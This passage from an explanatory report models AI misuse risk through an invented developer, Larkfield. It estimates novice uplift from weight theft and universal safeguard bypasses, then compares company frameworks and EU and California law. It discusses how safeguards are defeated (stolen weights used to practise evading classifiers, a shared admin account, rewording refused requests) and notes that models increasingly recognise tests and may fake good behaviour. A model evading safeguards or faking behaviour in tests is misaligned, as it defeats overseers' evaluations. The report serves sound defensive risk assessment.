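| Chance of theft in a year | 3.0% to 26.7% | 0.0185 to 0.0196 |
| Share of thefts that give novices a copy | None to all | 0.0184 to 0.0200 |
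| Days a year with a public bypass open | 5 to 90 | 0.0168 to 0.0278 |
| Attempts a year | 5 to 20 | 0.0094 to 0.0374 |
| Time the safeguards add | 2.6 hours per request to none | 0.0187 to 0.063 |

A ninefold change in the chance of theft moves the total by only 6 per cent, so another penetration test could at best settle a difference of 0.0011. If the safeguards add no time, however, the total more than triples. To improve this estimate, Larkfield should therefore spend its next month of testing on the safeguards, in particular on whether novices could find or obtain a universal bypass that stays open. Evidence about the number of attempts would also help.

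*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the cyberattack study, recommends using risk models in this way to find where more evaluation would help most. In the cyberattack models, all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty. But those models fix access at 100 per cent, so they can't show how much uncertainty about safeguards matters.

The ranking changes for a board worried mainly about the largest attacks, which would have good reason to pay for the penetration test. Across the same range of theft estimates, the thief's own contribution rises from 0.0003 to 0.0027 successes a year. If each success did $275 million of damage, the expected damage would be about $80,000 to $730,000 a year, compared with $187,000 for the novices.

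Changing one input at a time can also miss the effect of inputs changing together. If the chance of theft were 26.7 per cent and every theft gave novices a copy, their uplift would rise to 0.0247, a bigger increase than the two changes produce separately. A simulation like the one in the cyberattack study varies all the inputs together, so it would include such cases.

### When several defences fail together

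The calculation so far treats theft and safeguard failure as independent, but one insider or one flaw can cause both. The same engineer may have permission to copy the weights and to change the classifiers' settings. An intruder who takes the weights may also take the classifiers, then practise evading them in private without risking a ban.

A shared weakness can undermine safeguards just as it can the steps of a theft. Suppose three safeguards each let 10 per cent of attempts through, so that 0.1 per cent get past all three if they fail independently. With a 2 per cent chance that someone controls an administrator's account that can switch all three off, the share becomes:

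0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 per cent

The account makes a complete failure about 20 times as likely. Making one of the safeguards ten times better would barely change the result, but dividing the account's powers between several people could remove most of the risk.

For Larkfield's novices, a link between theft and bypasses has a smaller effect on the average. If every theft led to a public bypass that stayed open for the rest of the year, their uplift would rise from 0.0187 to 0.0200. The larger effect is to concentrate the harm in the same years. The uplift is 0.0158 in a normal year, but in a year that begins with both the novices and the thief holding a stolen copy, it is 0.063 for the novices plus 0.01 for the thief, more than four times as much. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount, which an average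 doesn't show.

A Bayesian network can represent such links. In the cyberattack models, the AI system's benchmark scores affect many of the factors, so a stronger system raises them together. Larkfield could add the administrator's account in the same way, as a shared cause of theft and safeguard failure. The simulation would first draw whether someone controls the account, then use the probabilities that apply in that case for everything else.

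### Attackers who switch to another model

The estimate so far leaves out novices who switch to another company's model. Suppose that model gives novices half the uplift that Larkfield's would give without safeguards, or 0.0315 successes a year, and its safeguards don't slow them down.

| | No rival model | Weaker rival model available |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes without Larkfield's model | 0.0190 | 0.0505 |
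| Added by Larkfield's model | 0.0187 | 0.0019 |
| Total | 0.0377 | 0.0524 |

While Larkfield's safeguards hold, its model is less useful to novices than the rival's, so they use the rival's. Larkfield's model adds to the risk only during the 6.2 per cent of the year when a public bypass or a stolen copy is available, and then it adds only the difference between the two models. Its added risk falls by about 90 per cent, although novices succeed more often than before.

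Theft's share of Larkfield's added risk also rises, from about 2 to 11 per cent, because the time when the safeguards hold no longer adds any risk.

This reasoning is easy to abuse. If two companies offered equally dangerous models with weak safeguards, each could correctly claim that its model added no risk, since attackers could use the other's. Larkfield should therefore report the total risk as well as its own contribution, and state which other models it assumed attackers could use.

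### How quickly open models catch up

The most important alternative for attackers is usually a model with public weights, because nobody can withdraw it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from January to May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when no closed model was clearly better on an index that combines many benchmarks. The lag was six months under a stricter rule that required the open model's score to be higher.

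If Larkfield's model was among the best when it came out, a stolen copy would give novices an advantage only until a comparable open model appeared. If that took four months, only thefts in those four months would matter. These are a third of the year's thefts, and the advantage would last two months on average instead of six, so the effect of theft on the novices would fall to a ninth of the earlier figure. In general, if the open model took g months to appear, with g up to 12, the earlier figure would be multiplied by (g/12)².

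| Time until open models catch up | Share of the year when a stolen copy helps novices |
|---|---|
| More than a year after a theft | 0.68% |
| 8 months | 0.30% |
| 6 months | 0.17% |
| 4 months | 0.08% |

The real decline would be gradual, because open models improve in steps, and it would also stop old stolen copies from adding much risk in later years. But once an equally capable open model exists, novices can download it instead of getting past Larkfield's safeguards, and their expected successes rise to 0.082 a year however well Larkfield protects its own model.

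Attackers might switch to open models even sooner to save money. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the cost of long simulated network attacks. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open models. The open models' safeguards did little to impede the tests.

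### When the open-model argument fails

A lag of four months describes general ability, but Larkfield is concerned with network attacks. AISI found that on short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on a simulated 32-step attack it matched only those released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. However, in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for cyberattacks at its release, but significantly less capable than the best closed American models. Seven months is therefore a more cautious choice for Larkfield than four. A developer concerned about biological weapons would need a separate comparison, since AISI warns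 against applying its results to other skills.

The benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks, which developers can't tune their models to pass, as on public ones. The private results may overstate the gap, though, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the original. Epoch AI thinks its own four-month estimate of the gap may be too low, partly because leading companies don't always release their best models.

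An average lag is least reliable after a sudden advance. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. If Larkfield's model were a similar advance, a thief might keep the advantage for much longer than seven months. A thief who took the weights before release would gain extra time.

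Open models also catch up only if their developers keep publishing them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. By October, Epoch AI was ranking it among open-weight models, so the restriction seems to have delayed wider access by weeks. A longer delay, or a decision to keep the next model closed, would make a stolen copy of Larkfield's model more valuable.

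Theft can also affect the progress of open models. If their developers learn partly by distilling closed models, better protection against distillation could slow them down. A developer that stole Larkfield's weights could use them to improve an open model and release it sooner. Larkfield would then be wrong to subtract the help available from that open model, because the theft would have caused some of that help.

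Two models with the same general ability may differ in what they will help with. An open model's developer can remove dangerous material from its training data before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen closed weights could pose risks similar to those of open weights, but potentially without any of the mitigations. This difference matters less for network attacks, where AISI met few obstacles, than it might for biology.

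Larkfield can check the comparison directly by running its own break-in tasks on the best open model. Larkfield's model completed 60 per cent of them. If the open model completed 55 per cent, stealing Larkfield's model would give attackers little extra help with those tasks, however far open models lag on average. If it completed 20 per cent, Larkfield should keep the full theft estimate and repeat the test when the next open model appears.

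## How developers and regulators use the estimates

Larkfield estimates that its model would add about 0.0187 successful novice attacks a year, but its board can't decide whether to release the model until it sets a limit on added risk. The limit is a judgement about how much risk the public should have to accept in return for the model's benefits, and testing can't determine it. The board should set the limit before seeing the estimate, because otherwise it could choose one that the model already meets.

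Suppose the board tolerates 0.03 extra successes a year, another invented figure. The best estimate is below that level, but if novices make twice as many attempts as Larkfield expects, the figure rises to 0.0374. Raman and colleagues say a developer can compare the average estimate with the threshold or, more cautiously, compare the upper end of the range. If the range overlaps the threshold, they recommend testing a larger sample to narrow it. That would help if Larkfield were unsure how well novices perform, but it is unsure how many people will try, which a larger trial can't show, though Larkfield can still lower the whole range.

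| Decision | Best estimate | With twice as many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | 0.0187 | 0.0374 |
| Strengthen: public bypasses stay open for 5 days a year instead of 20 | 0.0168 | 0.0335 |
| Restrict: identity checks keep out three in four novices | 0.0050 | 0.0100 |
| Delay the release | 0.0004 | 0.0009 |

On the cautious comparison, faster repairs are not enough, and Larkfield should restrict or delay the model. If it delays, thieves can still take the weights from its servers. If it restricts access, identity checks will turn away some honest customers, but Larkfield could relax the checks once it has evidence about how many novices actually attempt misuse.

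The answer also depends on which harms the tolerated level covers. If each successful attack does $10 million of damage, the limit of 0.03 successes a year equals $300,000 a year, and the novices account for $187,000 of that. If the group that steals the weights does $275 million of damage per success, it adds $187,000, which brings the total to $374,000 and over the limit. Identity checks would lower the total to $237,000 by reducing the novices' share, but only better protection of the weights would reduce the thief's share.

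### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A limit such as 0.03 successes a year is a risk threshold, because it combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for risk thresholds because they apply directly to what people care about and let a company compare very different dangers on one scale. It also argues that a capability threshold contains an unstated judgement about risk, which outsiders can't easily examine or dispute.

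Other industries already work this way. Raman and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration considers how likely a medical device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to hurt a patient, and how many patients are exposed. These resemble the links in Larkfield's chain, but Larkfield has no record of attacks with its model, whereas device makers can count malfunctions.

Koessler and colleagues don't yet recommend that companies let risk estimates alone decide releases. They distinguish direct use, in which a company compares its estimate with a risk threshold and acts on the result, from indirect use, in which the risk threshold helps the company set a capability threshold. They currently prefer indirect use, and think governments are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is too much.

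Larkfield could convert its threshold into a test score. Its model completed 60 per cent of the break-in tasks and would add 0.063 successes a year without safeguards. If the added risk rose in proportion to the score, a model that scored about 29 per cent would reach the threshold of 0.03. Larkfield might therefore require safeguards for any model that scores above 20 per cent, which leaves a margin for error. The proportional relationship is only a guess, and Larkfield would have to revise it, but staff testing the next model could follow a clear rule without estimating how many criminals there are.

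Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but measuring it avoids the compounding uncertainties of estimating likelihood. They want thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed one, which is easier for a test score than for a forecast of attacks. They also recommend combining several kinds of evidence when no single measure is reliable, and acting at a "substantial" increase in risk instead of waiting for a severe one. For models whose weights a developer plans to publish, they suggest a limit about halfway to the level of a human expert.

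They also argue that some thresholds should ignore safeguards entirely, because in early 2025 people could trivially get around virtually all of them. That argument is weaker now. In July 2026, FAR.AI's trials found no universal bypass for two leading models, though the UK institute's specialists had defeated the safeguards on one of them before its launch. A developer can reasonably give tested safeguards some credit, as Larkfield does, but should withdraw it when someone finds a bypass.

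A threshold for added risk can also let total risk keep growing. If every developer compares its new model only with the models already available, each can justify a small increase. Raman and colleagues call this a "slippery slope". It is especially serious when weights are public, because nobody can withdraw them.

### How four developers decide

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which is voluntary and took effect on 8 July 2026, describes what a developer should be able to argue once a model reaches certain capabilities. The first threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A developer with such a model should have a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing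 the weights.

The policy is close to Larkfield's approach because it covers both weight theft and the defeat of safeguards, and concerns the change in likelihood. However, it doesn't quantify "significantly" or specify a time period for "likely", so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

The policy considers different attackers depending on what the model can do. For models that could help with known weapons, it calls for precautions against opportunistic theft. For models that could help with novel weapons, it assumes a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and calls for security at roughly RAND's level 4. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, the argument must also cover malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and teams backed by leading states.

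These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following all of them if its competitors don't. At the novel-weapons threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones, which it calls ASL-3, to more kinds of use. According to Anthropic's (2026) change log, a May 2025 revision excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. Security reviews in late 2026 reportedly placed the company at or just below RAND's level 3. A model over the novel-weapons threshold would therefore need better protection than Anthropic appears to have had.

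According to Anthropic's summary of its newest tests, Claude Opus 5.5 does not reach the higher capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomy. This finding is a reason not to require level 4 security, but it is not an estimate of how likely attackers are to steal the model's weights or bypass its safeguards.

Under the policy, Anthropic makes that judgement in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report must assess the risk that remains after the company's protections and explain whether the benefits justify it. In one report, Anthropic covered weight security, classifiers, access controls and its bounty programme in a single chapter on known chemical and biological weapons, followed by an overall assessment. The reports rate risk in words, and the August edition rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low", with substantial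 uncertainty, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Larkfield's question about network attacks would get no rating under this policy. According to rud.is, cyberattacks are not one of its four threat models, although they drove more of the changes in the August report than anything else. Anthropic has nonetheless made two decisions to restrict such uses, in Larkfield's sense of the term. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms, with extra safeguards on Fable, the form for general use. For the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic decided to block work such as penetration testing until it could limit access to "known good actors".

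The August report also corrected an earlier risk rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had left its biological-weapons classifiers off for eleven months on platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised its assessment of what the risk had been in February 2026, when it published its first Risk Report, from "very low" to "low", and concluded that other unknown problems of the same kind were now more likely.

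The February estimate was wrong because nobody had considered those platforms as a way to reach the model, and more red-teaming of the public service would not have revealed the mistake. Larkfield could test the effect of a similar gap. If 5 per cent of its novices had free use of the model through an unguarded channel all year, they would add about 0.0024 successes, or 13 per cent of its total. That figure is more useful to a company with thousands of contractors than a change in the word used to describe the risk.

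Anthropic found this error itself, and outsiders can check only some of its conclusions. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve the report, which partly addresses the slippery slope. Outside review is required only when the trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information.

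One such review, by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the February report did not adequately support its argument about automated research. That argument was not about theft or bypasses, and no comparable outside review of the theft and bypass estimates is public. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*) found the August edition somewhat reassuring, but only on the presumption that Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst.

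The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help with known threats, and "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The framework sets no maximum probability of weight theft or safeguard bypass.

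In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It released a version that refuses advanced cyber requests and limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. Restricting access reduces how many people can misuse those functions, but it does not prevent theft of the weights.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also starts from capabilities. One of its levels covers a model that helps people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each level, the framework recommends security in line with one of RAND's security levels. When a model reaches a misuse level, an internal governance body has to approve a safety case before release, with likelihood judged in words rather than numbers.

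xAI has the most specific number. Its risk management framework of August 2025 accepts a model for release if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests about biological and chemical weapons. Anyone with the test set can check that, which is a real advantage over "significantly more likely". But the number measures answers, not attackers. If a model answers each request with a 5 per cent chance, independently of the others, someone who rewords a question 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of an answer. The criterion also has no bearing on weight theft.

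| Developer | How it expresses likelihood | Attackers | Who decides or checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Words, such as "low" | From people with basic training to state-backed teams, depending on capability | Chief executive and scaling officer; outside reviewers in some cases |
| OpenAI | Words, such as "sufficiently minimise" | For biological and chemical weapons, novices at High and experts at Critical | Internal advisory group, leadership and a board committee |
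| Google DeepMind | Words, in a safety case | For weapons, people with low to medium resources | Internal governance body |
| xAI | A number, but for answers to restricted requests | Not part of the criterion | Internal staff responsible for each risk |

None of the four companies publishes a yearly probability of weight theft or of a sustained bypass of its safeguards. They may have good reasons, since such a number would be very uncertain and might help attackers. So outsiders can't compare the companies' risks or find out later whether a company's estimates were accurate.

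### What the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring the estimates. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", its term for large-scale harms from those models. The Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way to show compliance, and its safety and security chapter sets out the work in detail. Companies that sign it promise to:

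- estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers or in words
- define in advance which levels of risk they will accept, with a safety margin
- use safeguards that hold up under adversarial pressure, such as attempts at a bypass
- set a security goal that names the attackers it should stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state and insiders

The code lets a company describe a risk as "unlikely" with "high" impact, so Anthropic's way of rating risk would be acceptable in form. It also requires companies to define their risk levels at least partly by capability. Companies don't have to protect the weights of a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, for the same reason that theft of Larkfield's model would matter little once an open model caught up. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company can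 show that the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

The legal duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission enforces the Act rather than the code, and the Act sets no maximum probability of theft or bypass. The Commission could therefore punish a company more easily for a missing or careless estimate than for a high one.

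California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and how they secure unreleased weights. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require an auditor to check the estimates.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that leads from evidence to the claim that a system's risk is acceptable. It is useful here because it forces a developer to show how a red team's hours or an expert's forecast supports the decision to release. Clymer and colleagues give an example for misuse safeguards. The developer first converts its verbal risk levels into numbers, so that it has a threshold, T, for expected harm. It then defends one main claim, that the model with its safeguards does not add more risk than T. Three others support it:

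1. The model can add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular path to harm (C1).
2. If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk through that path stays below T (C2).
3. The safeguards will stay in place, and keep working, for as long as the model is deployed (C3).

Most of Larkfield's work supports C2, which has three parts: the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within one month, its tests and uplift model give a cautious upper limit on the risk one month ahead, and that limit is below T. The second part contains further claims that a critic can examine one at a time, such as that the harmful requests in the test represent what attackers would ask for, and that the red team is more competent on average than the novices.

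Larkfield could not use the argument unchanged. C1 is false for its model, which could also help an organised group that steals the weights. Clymer and colleagues support C3 with the developer's procedures and the judgement that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Stealing the weights would let an outsider remove the safeguards, and Larkfield puts the yearly chance of theft at 6.8 per cent. Larkfield would need to add a second branch to the argument for theft, with its own estimates of damage and its own evidence from penetration tests.

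Developers also need to renew some of the evidence as models change. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that a model would behave in use as it did in tests, partly on the grounds that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. Models have since become more likely to recognise a test, so a developer in late 2026 would need new evidence that its own model cannot fake good behaviour that reliably.

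Several other claims are supported only by the words "expert assessment", including the claim that the developer chose the uplift model's inputs cautiously. Writing the argument down lets an outside reviewer quickly find these judgements, which could go unnoticed in a long report, but it doesn't make them any better.

### How long a developer has to respond

The promise to correct problems within a month would be worthless if the harm arrived sooner. Clymer and colleagues check this with a simulation of the worst case, in which a universal bypass suddenly defeats all the safeguards and the developer can't repair them. It works as follows:

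1. Simulated novices start their attempts at random times, with the safeguards working.
2. At a chosen moment, a universal bypass appears, and everyone who is partway through an attempt continues as if the model had no safeguards.
3. The program records when attempts succeed, repeats the simulation many times and calculates how the yearly rate of harm changes.

The rate rises gradually because novices still have work to do. With the example's inputs, it crosses the threshold after three months and later levels off. A developer that can restrict access within one month can therefore act before the rate crosses the threshold, even if it never finds a repair. Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month figure as an arbitrary stand-in for the time a real developer would need, and the three-month figure depends just as much on invented inputs.

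Larkfield's own invented inputs give a less reassuring answer. Its safeguards double the time a novice needs. Suppose a novice makes a 60-day attempt and gets a bypass for the last 20 days. The first 40 days, with the safeguards working, are worth 20 days without them, and the last 20 days count in full. The novice's chance of success is therefore the same as after 40 days with the pre-mitigation model. Repeating this calculation for every length of attempt, and interpolating linearly between the known points, gives the following rates.

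| Working days since the bypass appeared | Extra successes, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 0.031 |
| 60 | 0.048 |
| 120 | 0.056 |
| 180 | 0.063 |

The rate passes the tolerated 0.03 after about 18 working days, so a one-month response would be slightly too slow. The difference arises because six in ten of Larkfield's novices work for only 20 days, and within a month all of them have had the bypass from the start of their attempts. A brief period above 0.03 doesn't necessarily push the year's total above that level, but Larkfield can't count on the rate falling quickly. Novices keep the progress they made with the bypass, so closing it stops the rate from rising but doesn't immediately lower it.

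The simulation makes three assumptions of its own. The first is that a model with defeated safeguards is as useful as one that never had any, which is cautious. The second is that a novice's progress depends only on how far they have got and which model they are using. That may be wrong if a novice saves up the hardest questions and asks them all on the day a bypass appears. The third is that the bypass doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, but one that makes the news could attract people who had never considered it.

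Harm can also come much faster than in either calculation. Clymer and colleagues concede that a month is too long if a universal bypass would let someone cause large-scale harm within days. Larkfield's model may make that possible if it can operate software tools and complete weeks of work overnight. The safety case then couldn't depend on a later response, and Larkfield would have to withhold those functions from unvetted users from the start.

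### Revising the estimate after release

An estimate made before release goes out of date because many more people can attack a deployed service than any developer could hire to test it. Larkfield could keep its red team working after release, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, and combine the results with other evidence. It could also decide in advance which events require a new estimate.

| What Larkfield monitors | Event that requires a new estimate |
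|---|---|
| Red team and bounty results | A universal bypass, or a halving of the time needed for 50 requests |
| Public forums and black markets | A working bypass that anyone can copy or buy |
| Suspicious accounts | Signs of attempts at a pace of more than 10 a year |
| Every route to the model, including contractors' tools | Any route on which a safeguard is off |
| Systems that hold the weights | An unexplained transfer, or someone opening a decoy file |
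| Other companies' models | An open model that completes nearly as many break-in tasks |

A security plan that Anthropic published in 2024 included decoy model weights that no employee has reason to access. An alarm on these files is one of the few ways to detect a thief who is otherwise moving through the network unnoticed.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyber operations and biological misuse. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, which is some evidence that attackers were not yet getting much from the most capable models. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so the report doesn't show how many attempts there were.

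A new estimate is of little use if nobody is allowed to act on it. After a universal bypass appears, Larkfield has about 18 working days before the risk reaches the tolerated level. If it takes ten days to notice the bypass, it has eight left to decide and respond. It should let the staff on duty switch off the affected functions without waiting for the chief executive, and require a written estimate and senior approval to switch them on again. The pay of the people who can restrict access shouldn't depend on the product's sales. Clymer and colleagues also recommend drills before release, which would show whether eight days is enough.

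Company rules don't always require a new risk assessment after a safeguard bypass or a suspected theft. Between its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic promises an extra analysis only when it deploys a significantly more capable model, or when it has one in internal use that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. After a new bypass or suspected theft, the public might therefore wait up to six months for a revised assessment, unless the company chooses to publish one sooner.

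The EU code is stricter than California's law. Its signatories must update their assessment when they have reason to believe it no longer holds, and they must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, and a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury.

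No response can undo a theft's effect on the estimate, because Larkfield can't switch off a copy on someone else's computers. If novices get that copy, their added successes rise towards 0.063 a year, twice the tolerated level, and stay there until an equally capable open model makes the copy irrelevant. A Commission order to withdraw the model would apply only to the copy that Larkfield still controls.

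After a theft, Larkfield can still limit the damage by replacing the passwords and keys that the thief used, warning the authorities and likely victims, and helping defenders find the weaknesses that the model is good at exploiting. It should also raise its estimate of theft for its next model, because the same route might still be open. But it has to bring the risk of theft down to a level it can tolerate before it has weights worth stealing, because it can't release first and rely on correcting that risk within a month, as it might for a bypass.
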